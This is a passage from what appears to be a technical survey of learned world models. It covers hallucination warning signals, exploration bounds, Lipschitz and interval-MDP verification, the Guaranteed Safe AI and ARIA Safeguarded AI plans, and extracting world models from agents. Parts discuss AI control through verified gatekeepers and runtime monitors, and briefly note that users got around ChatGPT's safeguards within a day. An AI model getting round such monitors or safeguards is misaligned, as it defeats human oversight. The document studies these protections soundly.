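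Every transition in this test could occur under both distributions. But for a policy that leaves a hot vessel uncooled, the weight is infinite, so reweighting the operators' records cannot calibrate the prediction. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) handles such gaps by defining a region that contains most of the calibration data and using that region with conformal error sets to plan safely.

### Three warning signals in a large model

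Hansen and Wang ran the most extensive test of warning signals. Their dataset, MMBench2, contains 65,600 recordings, or 427 hours of video, from 210 simulated tasks such as walking, moving objects and playing arcade games. Each task has a simulator, so they can check predictions and collect more data. They trained a 350-million-parameter world model on 200 of the tasks, using a design based on Dreamer 4, and kept the other ten for testing.

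They use the word *hallucination* for predictions that look plausible but don't match the real dynamics, and they distinguish three kinds:

- **Perceptual:** the model misrepresents the scene before predicting anything. It may reconstruct an unfamiliar maze with the walls of a maze from its training data.
- **Action-ignoring:** the prediction hardly depends on the action. Swapping actions between recordings then barely changes the error.
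- **Scene-diverging:** something impossible happens during a rollout, such as a Pong ball jumping back into play after a point.

Hansen and Wang propose three warning signals, none of which needs labelled failures or extra training. The first measures how much a predicted frame's code changes when the model decodes it into an image and encodes it again. The second measures how much the model's estimate of the finished frame changes between passes, since the model refines each frame over several passes. The third measures how much the results vary when the model generates the same frame several times from different random noise. Because all three signals rise when a lot is moving, Hansen and Wang divide each by the usual amount of motion in the scene.

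On about 9,000 held-out sequences from the training tasks, higher values of each signal went with worse rollouts (correlation magnitude about 0.80). Hansen and Wang also measured how well the signals detect two of the failures. Each score below is the chance that a failure receives a stronger warning than a success, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Signal | Ignored actions | Diverging scenes |
|---|---|---|
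| Change after decoding and re-encoding | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Movement between passes | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Variation between random seeds | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Amount of motion alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Distance to the nearest training data | 0.814 | 0.731 |

The signals are clearly useful for detecting ignored actions, but for diverging scenes they are hardly better than measuring how much the scene moves. The correlations also come from tasks in the training set, so they don't show how well the signals work on an unfamiliar task. Variation between random seeds is a less reliable sign of error in partly random environments, because even a perfect model should produce varied outcomes there.

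### Filling the gaps

Hansen and Wang argue that all three kinds of failure come mainly from poor data coverage. To test this, they first changed how often the model trained on each task. The 20 tasks with the most data supplied 26% of the frames, and the 20 with the least supplied 0.7%. Sampling all tasks equally improved rollouts and made predictions more sensitive to actions, without any new data.

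They then used a warning signal to choose new data. The model imagined several possible trajectories, and the system carried out the one with the strongest warning in the simulator. The researchers collected 50 trajectories per task in this way and trained the model further on them. For comparison, they did the same with data from other sources. A planner then used each version of the model on the ten unseen tasks, with scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

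| New data for the unseen tasks | Planning score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.276 |
| Doing nothing | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 0.228 |
| Trajectories chosen by the warning signal | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | 0.362 |
| Human play | 0.362 |
| All of these combined | 0.390 |

An agent that acted at random scored 0.118, so the self-chosen trajectories closed more than half the gap between no new data and expert or human data. These averages come from only three episodes per task, so small differences may be noise.

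Surprisingly, adding data from random actions greatly improved the predicted images but made planning worse than adding no data at all. Hansen and Wang suggest that random actions don't guarantee broad coverage, and that planning depends on accuracy in the narrow part of the state-action space that matters for the task. New data therefore have to cover the state-action pairs that the planner will query.

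There is good evidence that breadth of data matters for perception. The model's encoder, when trained without data from the unseen tasks, reconstructed their images very badly. Wan 2.1, a published encoder trained on far more varied video, reconstructed them about as well as images from the other tasks. The claim that coverage matters more than architecture is harder to support, because Hansen and Wang did not compare different architectures for predicting dynamics. In the comparison described earlier, Zhou and colleagues found that two designs trained on the same data could differ by 64 points on new tasks.

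Coverage also can't require data for every state-action pair. If each number is divided into ten bins, as earlier, MMBench2's 23 million frames could include at most one in 400 million of the possible actions, even if every frame showed the same state. The claim is more plausible if coverage means having enough examples of the inputs to each mechanism, but the warning signals don't identify those inputs.

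Hansen and Wang say it is unknown whether their findings hold for models with billions of parameters, or for real robots with noisy sensors and a partial view of their surroundings. They also mention the high cost of training large world models and the need for more varied data.

### How much exploration is enough?

*Reward-free exploration* is a theoretical version of the same problem. An agent explores without knowing its goal, and must then find a nearly optimal policy for any reward function that someone names, without collecting more data. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, give a method for environments with $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps. Up to logarithmic factors and smaller terms, the number of episodes it needs for policies within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and the minimum that any method needs, are

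$$\frac{H^5 S^2 A}{\varepsilon^2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{H^2 S^2 A}{\varepsilon^2}$$

For each state, the method sets a temporary reward for reaching it and uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find policies that reach it as often as possible. It then collects data by running a random mixture of these policies, which take random actions in the states they aim for. Except in states that are very hard to reach, no policy visits a state-action pair more than $2SAH$ times as often as this mixture does. This bounds the concentrability coefficient, although the bound is huge in a large environment.

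If the reward is known in advance, the number of episodes grows with $SA$ instead of $S^2A$, because the learner only has to estimate how good the next state will be, whereas an unknown reward can depend on the probability of any next state. For the 12-gauge plant, $S^2A$ is $2 \times 10^{25}$, which is also the number of entries in its full table. Choosing experiments well therefore doesn't solve the problem of the table's size unless the learner also uses some structure, such as factored dynamics.

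Exploration needs fewer samples when the possible goals are limited. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) proves that if the reward comes from a limited set of functions, the leading term in the number of samples grows with $SA$. For arbitrary rewards, it proves a lower bound of order $S^2AH^3/\varepsilon^2$ when the dynamics can differ from step to step.

Jin and colleagues' method ignores states that no policy can reach with more than a tiny probability. This is reasonable when every reward lies between 0 and 1, because such states hardly affect the average. It is less reasonable if one of those states is an explosion a million times as bad as the worst ordinary loss. Rescaling all rewards to lie between 0 and 1 would then shrink the ordinary ones by a factor of a million, so $\varepsilon$ would have to shrink by the same factor to keep the same precision.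 The number of episodes would grow by a factor of $10^{12}$.

### Choosing where to explore

Some developers can choose the environment as well as the actions. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (Rigter, Jiang and Posner, 2023) introduces WAKER, a method that trains one world model on many versions of an environment, such as terrain of different steepness or rooms with different numbers of blocks. WAKER estimates the model's error in each version from ensemble disagreement and collects more data where the estimate is high. It picks a version at random one time in five so that none is left out.

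The reason for targeting the highest error comes from the simulation lemma. Rigter and colleagues bound how much reward an agent can lose in version $\theta$ by relying on the model, whatever its goal turns out to be:

$$\text{loss}_\theta \le \frac{4\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; \mathbb{E}_{(z,a) \sim \pi^{\text{expl}}_\theta}\big[\mathrm{TV}(\hat P, P)\big]$$

Here $z$ is the model's internal state and $\pi^{\text{expl}}_\theta$ is the policy under which the model's average error is largest. Reducing the largest such error across all versions therefore reduces the largest possible loss. The bound assumes that the encoder keeps all the information needed for prediction and that the agent finds the best policy in the model.

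Rigter and colleagues tested policies in 100 random versions of each environment and averaged the worst ten results. On a task of sorting blocks, WAKER scored 0.71, compared with 0.40 for choosing versions at random and 0.24 for using only the hardest version. WAKER also reduced the actual prediction error on the worst 10% of trajectories. In rooms with one more block than any in training, its average score over all the block tasks was 0.53, compared with 0.33 for random choice. These gains depended on a good exploration policy. When the agent explored with random actions, the worst-case score for sorting was close to zero for both WAKER and random choice.

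Like WAKER, Hansen and Wang's method sends an agent to where the model is most likely to be wrong. This is harmless in a simulator, but in the small plant the agent might well leave a hot vessel uncooled.

### Correcting a prediction without retraining

When new data are too dangerous or expensive to collect, another option is to repair predictions as the model makes them. Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026), in *MEND*, train a separate network on recorded transitions. They add random noise to the real next state, and the network learns which direction leads back to a valid state. Given a prediction $\hat z$ from the world model, it returns a correction $g(\hat z \mid z)$ that depends on the current state $z$. A large correction is a warning, and its largest components show which parts of the image are probably wrong. The corrected prediction is

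$$\hat z + \sigma^2 g(\hat z \mid z)$$

where $\sigma$ is the assumed size of the noise. The full method repeats small steps of this kind.

Alrasheed and colleagues applied MEND to DINO-WM in two navigation tasks. MEND gave the worse of two predictions a stronger warning 80% of the time in the first task and 69% in the second. A single correction reduced the average error by 6.4% and 3.0%, respectively, and improved nearly every prediction. In rollouts on the first task, correcting every step reduced the error by 8.2% at the first step but only 3.5% at the ninth. The researchers did not test whether MEND improves planning.

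MEND checks whether any action could lead from the current state to the predicted one, but not whether the action the agent is considering could. A further check on whether the transition matched the action did no better than chance. In the small plant, MEND would therefore accept the prediction that a hot vessel returns to normal with the cooling off, because hot vessels returned to normal in 497 records, all with full cooling. If a model correctly predicted that the vessel would burst, MEND would probably flag the prediction and move it towards a state the operators had seen before.

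## Guarantees for whole regions of states and actions

Warning signals rank predictions, and conformal prediction limits the average share of misses, but neither guarantees anything about a particular untried pair. A region of continuous states and actions contains infinitely many pairs, and an engineer can test only finitely many. Finitely many tests are enough if the engineer can also assume a limit on how much the effects of neighbouring pairs differ.

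### How far a single test reaches

Write $x$ for the list of numbers that describes a state-action pair, $f(x)$ for the true next state and $\hat f(x)$ for the predicted one. Assume that for any two pairs a distance $r$ apart, the true next states differ by at most $L_f\, r$ and the predictions by at most $L_{\hat f}\, r$. Mathematicians call such functions Lipschitz continuous. Suppose a test at $x_0$ finds an error of $e_0$. At a pair $x$ a distance $r$ away, the error is then at most

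$$\|\hat f(x) - f(x)\| \le \underbrace{\|\hat f(x) - \hat f(x_0)\|}_{\le L_{\hat f}\, r} + \underbrace{\|\hat f(x_0) - f(x_0)\|}_{=\, e_0} + \underbrace{\|f(x_0) - f(x)\|}_{\le L_f\, r} \le e_0 + (L_f + L_{\hat f})\, r$$

In the heated vessel example, the true rule is $z' = 0.9z + 0.5a$ and the expert always chooses $a = -0.8z$. A model that has learned $z' = 0.5z$ makes no error at the expert's pair $z = 1$, $a = -0.8$. Per unit of distance between state-action pairs, the true next temperature changes by at most 1.03 and the prediction by at most 0.5. The pair $z = 1$, $a = 1$ is 1.8 units away, so the bound allows an error of up to 2.75 there, while the real error is 0.9. The bound is loose because it assumes that the true temperature and the prediction change at their maximum rates in opposite directions, but it correctly allows for a large error on an action the expert never took.

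An engineer can cover a whole region by dividing it into a grid and testing the centre of each cell. The table uses a range of 0 to 1 for every number in the state and action, and a grid spacing of 0.1.

| Numbers in the state and action | Cells to test | Time at one trial a second | Greatest distance to a tested pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $10^4$ | Under 3 hours | 0.10 |
| 20 | $10^{20}$ | 3 trillion years | 0.22 |

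If both rates are 1, the distance can add as much as 0.2 to the tested error in four dimensions and 0.45 in 20. Reducing 0.45 to 0.2 would take 23 divisions per dimension instead of ten, or more than $10^{27}$ cells. Factored dynamics would greatly reduce the number of cells, since 20 mechanisms with four inputs each need only 20 grids of $10^4$ cells.

The bound also extends to rollouts that stay inside the region. If the one-step error there is at most $e$, each step multiplies the accumulated error by the rate at which the true next state changes with the current one, then adds at most $e$. In the heated vessel, that rate is 0.9 for a fixed sequence of actions, so the total error never exceeds $10e$. In a system with a rate of 1.1, the bound after 50 steps is more than $1{,}100e$.

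Engineers can compute an upper limit on $L_{\hat f}$ from a network's parameters, although it is often far too high. An upper limit on $L_f$ has to come from knowledge of the plant, such as the heater's maximum power and the heat capacity of the vessel's contents. Tests can't supply it. Comparing two trials gives only a lower limit, because the plant's response could change much more steeply somewhere between them.

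### Where effects jump

Contact breaks the smoothness assumption. Suppose a robot's gripper closes at the edge of a peg and then rises by 100 millimetres. Either the peg rises too or it stays on the table. If shifting the gripper by one millimetre changes which of these happens, the peg's final height changes at a rate of at least 100 millimetres per millimetre of shift. If a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre is enough, the rate is at least 10,000. With perfectly rigid objects, the rate has no finite limit. With real objects, the limit may be finite but so high that the grid would have to be impractically fine. A successful test on one side of the edge therefore gives no information about a state-action pair just across it.

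An engineer who knows where the edge lies can apply the bound separately on each side and treat the cells that straddle it as unknown. Randomness can also help by limiting how quickly the probability of an outcome changes, although the outcome of a single attempt still changes abruptly. If the gripper's position varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of one millimetre, the probability of catching the peg changes by at most 40 percentage points per millimetre of commanded movement.

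Long-run values can jump too. In *Coarse-Grained Smoothness for Reinforcement Learning in Metric Spaces*, Gottesman et al. show that action values are not Lipschitz continuous in many typical environments, although researchers commonly assume they are. They propose a coarser definition of smoothness that applies more widely and gives tighter bounds on the values.

### Grouping states into cells

An alternative to bounding the error of each prediction is to replace the continuous system with a finite one that allows for everything the continuous one might do. The engineer groups the states into cells and, for each cell $c$ and action $a$, finds a lower and an upper bound on the probability of moving to each cell $c'$:

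$$\underline{P}(c' \mid c,a) \;\le\; P(c' \mid s,a) \;\le\; \overline{P}(c' \mid c,a) \qquad \text{for every state } s \text{ in } c$$

The result is an *interval Markov decision process*. A checking program calculates how well a policy would do if every probability took the least favourable value its interval allows. If the intervals are correct, the real system does at least that well from all the infinitely many states in the cells.

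A small example has two cells, normal and hot, and a policy that always uses full cooling. An engineer runs 10,000 trials from the middle of each cell. The vessel turns hot in 10% of the trials that start normal and stays hot in 30% of those that start hot. With so many trials, each figure has less than a one-in-1,000 chance of being more than two percentage points from the true probability at that temperature. The engineer also assumes that the probability anywhere in a cell is within three points of the probability at its middle. The chance of being hot at the next step is then between 5% and 15% from anywhere in the normal cell, and between 25% and 35% from anywhere in the hot one.

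Let $h_t$ be the probability that a vessel that started normal is hot after $t$ steps. In the worst case,

$$h_{t+1} = 0.35\,h_t + 0.15\,(1-h_t) = 0.15 + 0.2\,h_t$$

This gives 15%, 18%, 18.6% and so on, never exceeding 18.75%. The real probabilities depend on the exact temperature within a cell, which depends on what happened earlier, but the bound still holds because the calculation allows for the worst values at every step.

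If the safety rule permits a 20% chance of being hot at any step, the engineer has proved that the policy satisfies it. If the rule permits only 15%, the check is inconclusive, even though the long-run chance calculated from the two measured figures alone is 12.5%. More trials would lower the bound only to 16.25%, because three percentage points of the margin on either side of each measured figure come from differences within the cells. The engineer would need smaller cells to bring the bound down to 15%.

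Grouping can lose much more than this when a system is nearly deterministic. Suppose a vessel always cools by one degree per step and each cell is five degrees wide. At each step the vessel stays in its cell unless it is in the cell's lowest degree. The interval for the probability of staying is therefore 0 to 1, and in the worst case the vessel stays for ever. The check can't prove that the vessel cools at all, although the vessel is certain to leave the cell within five steps.

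In larger systems, the number of worst cases to consider could be a problem. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the number of extreme choices of probabilities grows exponentially with the number of possible next cells. With 21 next cells, there are nearly four million for a single cell and action. A program can find the worst one without listing them all. It sets every probability to its lower bound, then assigns the remaining probability to the worst next cells first, up to their upper bounds.

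Bahmani and colleagues used this kind of step to check policies against rules about behaviour over unlimited time, for example that a drone must eventually reach its target region, stay there and never get stuck. They tested it on a drone and a spacecraft subject to random disturbances. The largest models had 7,200 cells or 14.9 million possible transitions. These are big models for a proof, but cutting each of 13 dimensions in half would take 8,192 cells.

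### Where the intervals come from

The drone and spacecraft models came from an existing tool, built by Badings and colleagues, that constructs intervals from samples. According to Bahmani and colleagues, its method assumes that the dynamics are linear and already known, apart from random noise added to the next state. The same recorded disturbances can then be used for every state and action, so nobody has to try each cell. But the method learns only the noise from the data and must be given the effects of the actions.

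The same paper describes a 2025 method by Nazeri and colleagues that comes closer to the problem of untried pairs. It constructs intervals for systems whose dynamics are nonlinear and completely unknown, but it requires a known Lipschitz constant, which tests alone can't provide.

The number of samples needed for each cell and action grows slowly with the number of intervals. For a margin of two percentage points, a standard inequality requires about 4,600 samples to be 95% sure of one interval, and about 25,000 for each cell and action to be 95% sure that all the intervals in a model with 14.9 million transitions are correct at once. The main difficulty is getting samples from every cell under every action, or from close enough for a smoothness limit to bound the rest. If nobody will risk leaving a hot vessel uncooled and no smoothness limit applies, the only justified interval for that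 pair runs from 0 to 1.

Narrowing such intervals can make a model much simpler to check. Bahmani and colleagues call an interval model *stable* if each transition has either an upper bound of zero or a lower bound above zero. In a stable model, the worst-case choices can't cut or create any connection between cells. If an interval runs from zero to a positive number, the check becomes a game against an opponent who can remove the connection.

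Bahmani and colleagues remark that models from model-based reinforcement learning are naturally stable, since every observed transition gets a positive probability. This is a doubtful advantage for safety, because stability also requires an upper bound of zero for every transition that was never observed. A thousand trials without a burst vessel are still consistent with a 0.3% chance of a burst per trial. A model that gives a burst zero probability is easy to check, but it may omit the outcome that matters most for safety.

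### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to build safety cases for powerful AI systems on proofs of this general kind. Their proposal has three components:

- A **world model** is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world.
- A **safety specification** is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
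- A **verifier** produces a certificate, which others can check, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

For the chemical plant, the specification might be that the chance of a burst vessel stays below one in a million per year. The verifier would have to show that an AI controller meets this specification in an interval model of the plant.

The guarantee can be a proof that covers all inputs, a reliable upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a bound that converges to the correct value with more computation. The world model should include every future effect relevant to the specification, and where feasible it should err on the side of allowing too much. Such a model may permit outcomes that never happen but must not exclude any that could, a requirement that low average error does not ensure.

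Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't provide this kind of guarantee. In their example, a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene. Its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only under the same conditions. If other drivers get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them, the failure rate may rise. They add that users found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, even though it had been tested for months.

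The proposal doesn't require modelling everything, which would be hopeless. A participant in a forum discussion of the paper, also titled *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, notes that the world model has to predict only the variables that matter for the specification, and only for outputs the AI system may produce. This resembles value equivalence, with the specification in place of the reward, and has the same weakness, since the model need not predict a harm that the specification omits.

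### Missing pairs or a loose bound

David Dalrymple had proposed an earlier version of the plan in a forum post, *A list of core AI safety problems*. He argues that tests on part of the state space can't rule out failures elsewhere, so one needs an argument that covers *all* states, and that such arguments are possible. In practice, he adds, they would bound the probability of a catastrophe, because nobody knows enough about the world to exclude every unlucky coincidence.

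A commenter replied that this kind of checking looked infeasible even in principle, because the sets of states and actions are too large. A checker could query as many pairs as its budget allows and leave the rest unchecked. Or it could group states and actions until the problem fits the budget, but then the result would depend on the quality of the grouping. The commenter asked whether Dalrymple had a way to avoid this choice.

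Dalrymple agreed that any such check has to group a continuous state space into finitely many pieces, and that tighter bounds take more computing time. But he maintained that a finite amount of computation can produce a sound bound for a model with uncountably many states, and pointed the commenter to interval Markov decision processes. If the bound is too loose to justify a proposed policy, nobody deploys the policy, and the plan fails without causing a disaster.

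The two-cell vessel supports this reply. Its coarse grouping gave a bound of 18.75%, where finer cells might have given one nearer 12.5%, so the proof was less useful but still correct. The intervals covered every temperature in each cell, so no state-action pair was missing.

However, Dalrymple's claim concerns soundness *with respect to a model*. If the model is a set of equations, a program can compute how much the probabilities vary within a cell, but for a real plant the engineer had to assume the three-point limit on that variation, including at temperatures nobody tested. The commenter's worry about missing pairs therefore still applies when someone has to justify the intervals. If the limit is wrong, the proof's conclusion is also wrong and can understate the risk.

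Dalrymple also did not expect existing checking methods to scale well, and thought the plan would need AI systems to help search for proofs and a way to assemble large world models from parts. Dalrymple called assembling the models the hard part and gave the whole plan only about a 30% chance of working in time. A more doubtful critic, commenting on *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an explanation of the plan, found it very implausible that a good enough simulation would be as easy to make as the Large Hadron Collider.

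### Proofs that need no grid

Some proofs cover a continuous region without dividing it into cells. Suppose the heated vessel follows its true rule, the expert chooses $a = -0.8z$, and a disturbance $w$ of at most 0.5 in either direction acts at each step. Then $z' = 0.5z + w$. If the temperature is within 1 of the target, the next one satisfies

$$|z'| \le 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 = 1$$

so it is also within 1, and so is every later one. A single inequality covers infinitely many temperatures and an unlimited number of steps.

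The argument can also cover a range of possible rules. If the coefficient 0.9 could be anywhere from 0.85 to 0.95, and the coefficient 0.5 anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, then the vessel and the expert together multiply $z$ by at most 0.63. The temperature then stays within 1.4 of the target, because $0.63 \times 1.4 + 0.5$ is less than 1.4.

For complicated systems, the hard part is finding a region or function that makes such an argument work. A neural network can learn a candidate, which a separate program then checks. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan of a British research programme, Ammann calls these neural certificates and describes them as far easier to check than to find. An untrusted AI system can do the search as long as the checker is reliable.

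The programme belongs to ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and Dalrymple led it before Ammann. Its original aim was to show that advanced AI could control real systems under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". By 2026 the plan had changed. Ammann writes that AI had progressed faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to tools for formal modelling and proof. It is due to end in late 2027.

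The programme's applications now start with cybersecurity, which ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes as a shift away from an earlier focus on cyber-physical systems, in which software interacts with physical processes. Ammann cites encouraging precedents in software, such as seL4, a small operating-system core with a proof of correctness. It withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board.

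The effects of untried state-action pairs are also easier to predict in software, because a program's code determines what it will do in every situation. The transition function is therefore largely known instead of learned from examples. Researchers must still model the hardware, users and attackers, but much less depends on extrapolating from data. Success with software would show that proofs can handle very large state spaces, but it would be weaker evidence that anyone can learn a trustworthy model of a chemical plant. Ammann expects the programme to move on to physical systems such as energy networks and industrial processes as its tools mature.

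### A correct proof about the wrong model

In the heated vessel example, a valid proof can lead to a false conclusion about the real system. The rule $z' = 0.5z$ fits the steady expert's records perfectly. With the same disturbances as before, a verifier can use this rule to prove that the temperature stays within 1 of the target even without heating or cooling. But under those conditions the vessel actually follows $z' = 0.9z + w$, and a run of disturbances in one direction can push the temperature almost 5 away from the target.

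Replacing the learned rule with the full range of rules that fit the records would catch this, but a better verifier would not. With the full range, the proof would fail and the operators would keep the expert's policy. Whether a guarantee is safe to rely on therefore depends on whether the model's ranges include every possibility consistent with the data, which has to be established by evidence rather than proof.

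Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, draws a related distinction between prediction and assurance. Engineers may validate a self-driving car for certain visibility and sensor conditions, but once the car is on the road, someone or something has to determine whether those conditions still hold and what follows if they don't. Zou argues that current world models usually don't include such assumptions, so the system can't reason about them.

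Some assumptions can be monitored while a system runs. The proof for the two-cell vessel assumes that a normal vessel turns hot at most 15% of the time. If the vessel turns hot in 50 of the next 200 steps that start normal, the assumption is almost certainly wrong, because a count that high would occur in fewer than one in a thousand such runs if the assumption were true. Ammann's plan includes monitors that compare observations with the model and designs in which a backup controller can take over.

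Monitoring works much less well for rare disasters. If a model wrongly treats a burst vessel as impossible, monitoring won't reveal the error until the vessel bursts. Monitoring also covers only the state-action pairs the controller visits, so months of normal readings provide no evidence about what happens when a hot vessel's cooling is off.

The two kinds of uncertainty also combine in a way that limits what a proof can add:

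$$\Pr(\text{accident}) \le \Pr(\text{accident, if the model's ranges are correct}) + \Pr(\text{the ranges are wrong})$$

Suppose a verifier proves that the first term is at most one in a million, but engineers think there is a 1% chance that the ranges are wrong. Then they can only claim that the risk is at most about 1%. Proving a limit of one in a billion would hardly change that figure, but a well-chosen experiment on the doubtful pairs might.

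## What an agent's success at many goals shows about its model

An agent that succeeds at many different goals must know something about the effects of its actions. Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent does well enough on a wide enough range of goals, its choices alone are enough to estimate the environment's transition probabilities to within a stated error. This holds however the agent learned, even if its developers never trained a separate world model, so its choices could in principle provide evidence about state-action pairs that nobody has tried.

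The best policy for a single goal reveals very little about the environment. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026), an observer starts with no idea how an environment works and then learns the best policy for one reward. For a very broad class of rewards, this policy provides exactly $|S| \log_2 |A|$ bits of information about the environment. For the 12-gauge plant, that is about 4.3 trillion bits, or one bit for every 4.6 trillion entries in the full table.

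### The theorem

Richens and colleagues assume that the environment has finitely many states, that its transition probabilities never change and that the agent sees the full state. They also assume that the agent has at least two actions, follows a deterministic policy and can get from any state to any other.

A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as taking a certain action now, reaching a certain state at the next step, or reaching it eventually. The number of sub-goals is the goal's *depth*. A compound goal lists several sequences, and the agent achieves it by completing any one of them. An agent has a *failure rate* of $\delta$ if, on every goal of depth up to $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the highest chance that any policy could achieve.

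Under these assumptions, an observer can use the agent's choices to construct estimates that satisfy

$$|\hat P(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,a)| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big(1 - P(s' \mid s,a)\big)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

for every state, action and next state. With a depth of 99, a failure rate of 0.1 and a true probability of 0.5, the error is at most 0.075. The bound shrinks to zero as the depth grows, even for an agent with a high failure rate.

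The theorem's worst-case bound on the model's error is weak for rare events. If a vessel bursts once in a thousand trials, the same depth and failure rate allow an error of 0.0048, nearly five times the true probability. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's conditions without having learned that a burst is possible.

### Finding where the preference switches

Suppose an experimenter wants to know how likely a normal vessel is to turn hot at half cooling, and the true probability is 0.3. The experimenter gives the agent a compound goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

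- Set the cooling to half now. Then try half cooling on a normal vessel ten times, with the vessel turning hot *at most* $k$ times.
- Set the cooling to full now. Then carry out the same ten trials, with the vessel turning hot *more than* $k$ times.

After each trial, the agent brings the vessel back to normal, and it can take as long as it likes. Its best chance of success is therefore the probability of getting the required number of hot outcomes in ten independent trials:

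| $k$ | At most $k$ hot outcomes | More than $k$ hot outcomes | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 97.2% | Full cooling |
| 1 | 14.9% | 85.1% | Full cooling |
| 2 | 38.3% | 61.7% | Full cooling |
| 3 | 65.0% | 35.0% | Half cooling |
| 4 | 85.0% | 15.0% | Half cooling |

The experimenter raises $k$ until the agent's first action switches from full to half cooling. It switches at $k = 3$, and dividing 3 by the ten trials gives an estimate of 0.3. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 would have to switch at the same point. One with a failure rate of 0.5 could switch at 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate could range from 0.2 to 0.4. More trials give a finer estimate, but each trial adds two sub-goals, so $N$ trials require a depth of $2N+1$.

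The experimenter needs only the agent's first action and can stop the agent before any trial takes place. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state recovers the whole transition function.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, shows that simpler questions are enough. The experimenter can ask the agent to choose between getting a hot outcome in one trial and avoiding a hot outcome several times in a row. If the true probability of a hot outcome is 0.3, the best agent prefers avoiding it three times in a row (34% likely) to getting it once (30%), but prefers getting it once to avoiding it four times in a row (24%). These two choices show that the probability is between 0.276 and 0.318.

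Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to agents that see only part of the state, provided that the failure rate is below one half. The method needs this limit because an agent that chose between the two options by tossing a coin would always do at least half as well as the best agent, yet its choices would carry no information.

The extension also shows that the goals require little skill. Because they have no deadline, an agent can move at random after its first action and still succeed as often as possible. Success shows that the agent knows one probability and can do the arithmetic, but not that it can run a plant. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if agents also had to be quick. In the 12-gauge plant, an agent that wandered evenly through all trillion states at one step a second would take about 32,000 years, on average, to return to a particular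 state.

### The experiment and the one-step agent

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount. The extraction method had access only to the agents' choices.

| Greatest goal depth | Average error after 500 steps | After 10,000 steps |
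|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.066 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals helped much less when the agents had little experience, because querying an agent more precisely can't correct its mistakes. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the average error was still low. The theorem may be more useful in practice than its strict conditions suggest.

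However, these agents planned with an explicit world model, so it isn't surprising that their choices reflected one. Ten thousand steps also average 100 samples for each of the 100 state-action pairs. Estimating a probability of 0.2 directly from 100 samples gives a typical error of about 0.03, the same as in the table. The method seems to have recovered nearly everything the agents had learned from their data, but the experiment did not test pairs missing from those data.

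By contrast, Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of an agent that looks only one step ahead can't be used to bound any transition probability, even if the agent is optimal for every goal about the next state. Such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to bring about the desired state. For example, it might always pick full cooling to bring a hot vessel back to normal. That choice would be optimal if full cooling worked 90% of the time and the alternatives 10%, but also if the figures were 2% and 1%, or if all the settings worked equally well.

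### Certifying one transition at a time

The theorem makes the strong assumption that a single failure rate holds for every goal up to a given depth. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that no such rate can hold at all depths for an imperfect agent whose policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state and the goal. Such an agent does worse than the best agent at some goal. Suppose it is 99% as likely to succeed. A longer goal can require it to achieve that goal many times, returning to the start in between. After 69 repetitions its chance of success is less than half the best agent's, and after 459 it is less than 1% of the best agent's.

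This is consistent with the result of Richens and colleagues, because they fix the depth in advance and their proof needs only a small set of goals for each transition. But it means that no imperfect agent of this kind is competent at everything, so Lu and colleagues ask which individual transitions an agent has learned.

Their method again has the agent choose between two goals. One requires *exactly* $r$ hot outcomes in $N$ trials and the other exactly $r+1$. If the true probability is $p$, the ratio of their chances is

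$$\frac{\Pr(r+1)}{\Pr(r)} = \frac{N-r}{r+1} \cdot \frac{p}{1-p}$$

This is below 1 exactly when $p < (r+1)/(N+1)$. Each choice by a perfect agent therefore shows on which side of $(r+1)/(N+1)$ the probability lies. An agent with a failure rate of up to $\delta$ may choose wrongly when the two chances are close, which widens the range. For a failure rate below 0.5 on these goals, Lu and colleagues prove that

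$$|\hat P - p| \le \frac{1}{2(N+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,p(1-p)$$

With 49 trials, a failure rate of 0.1 and a true probability of 0.5, the two terms are 0.0125 and 0.03125, so the error is at most about 0.044. The earlier theorem gives 0.075 for the same number of trials. The paper's comparison is more favourable, apparently because it uses the same number in both formulas, even though the number stands for trials in one and sub-goals in the other.

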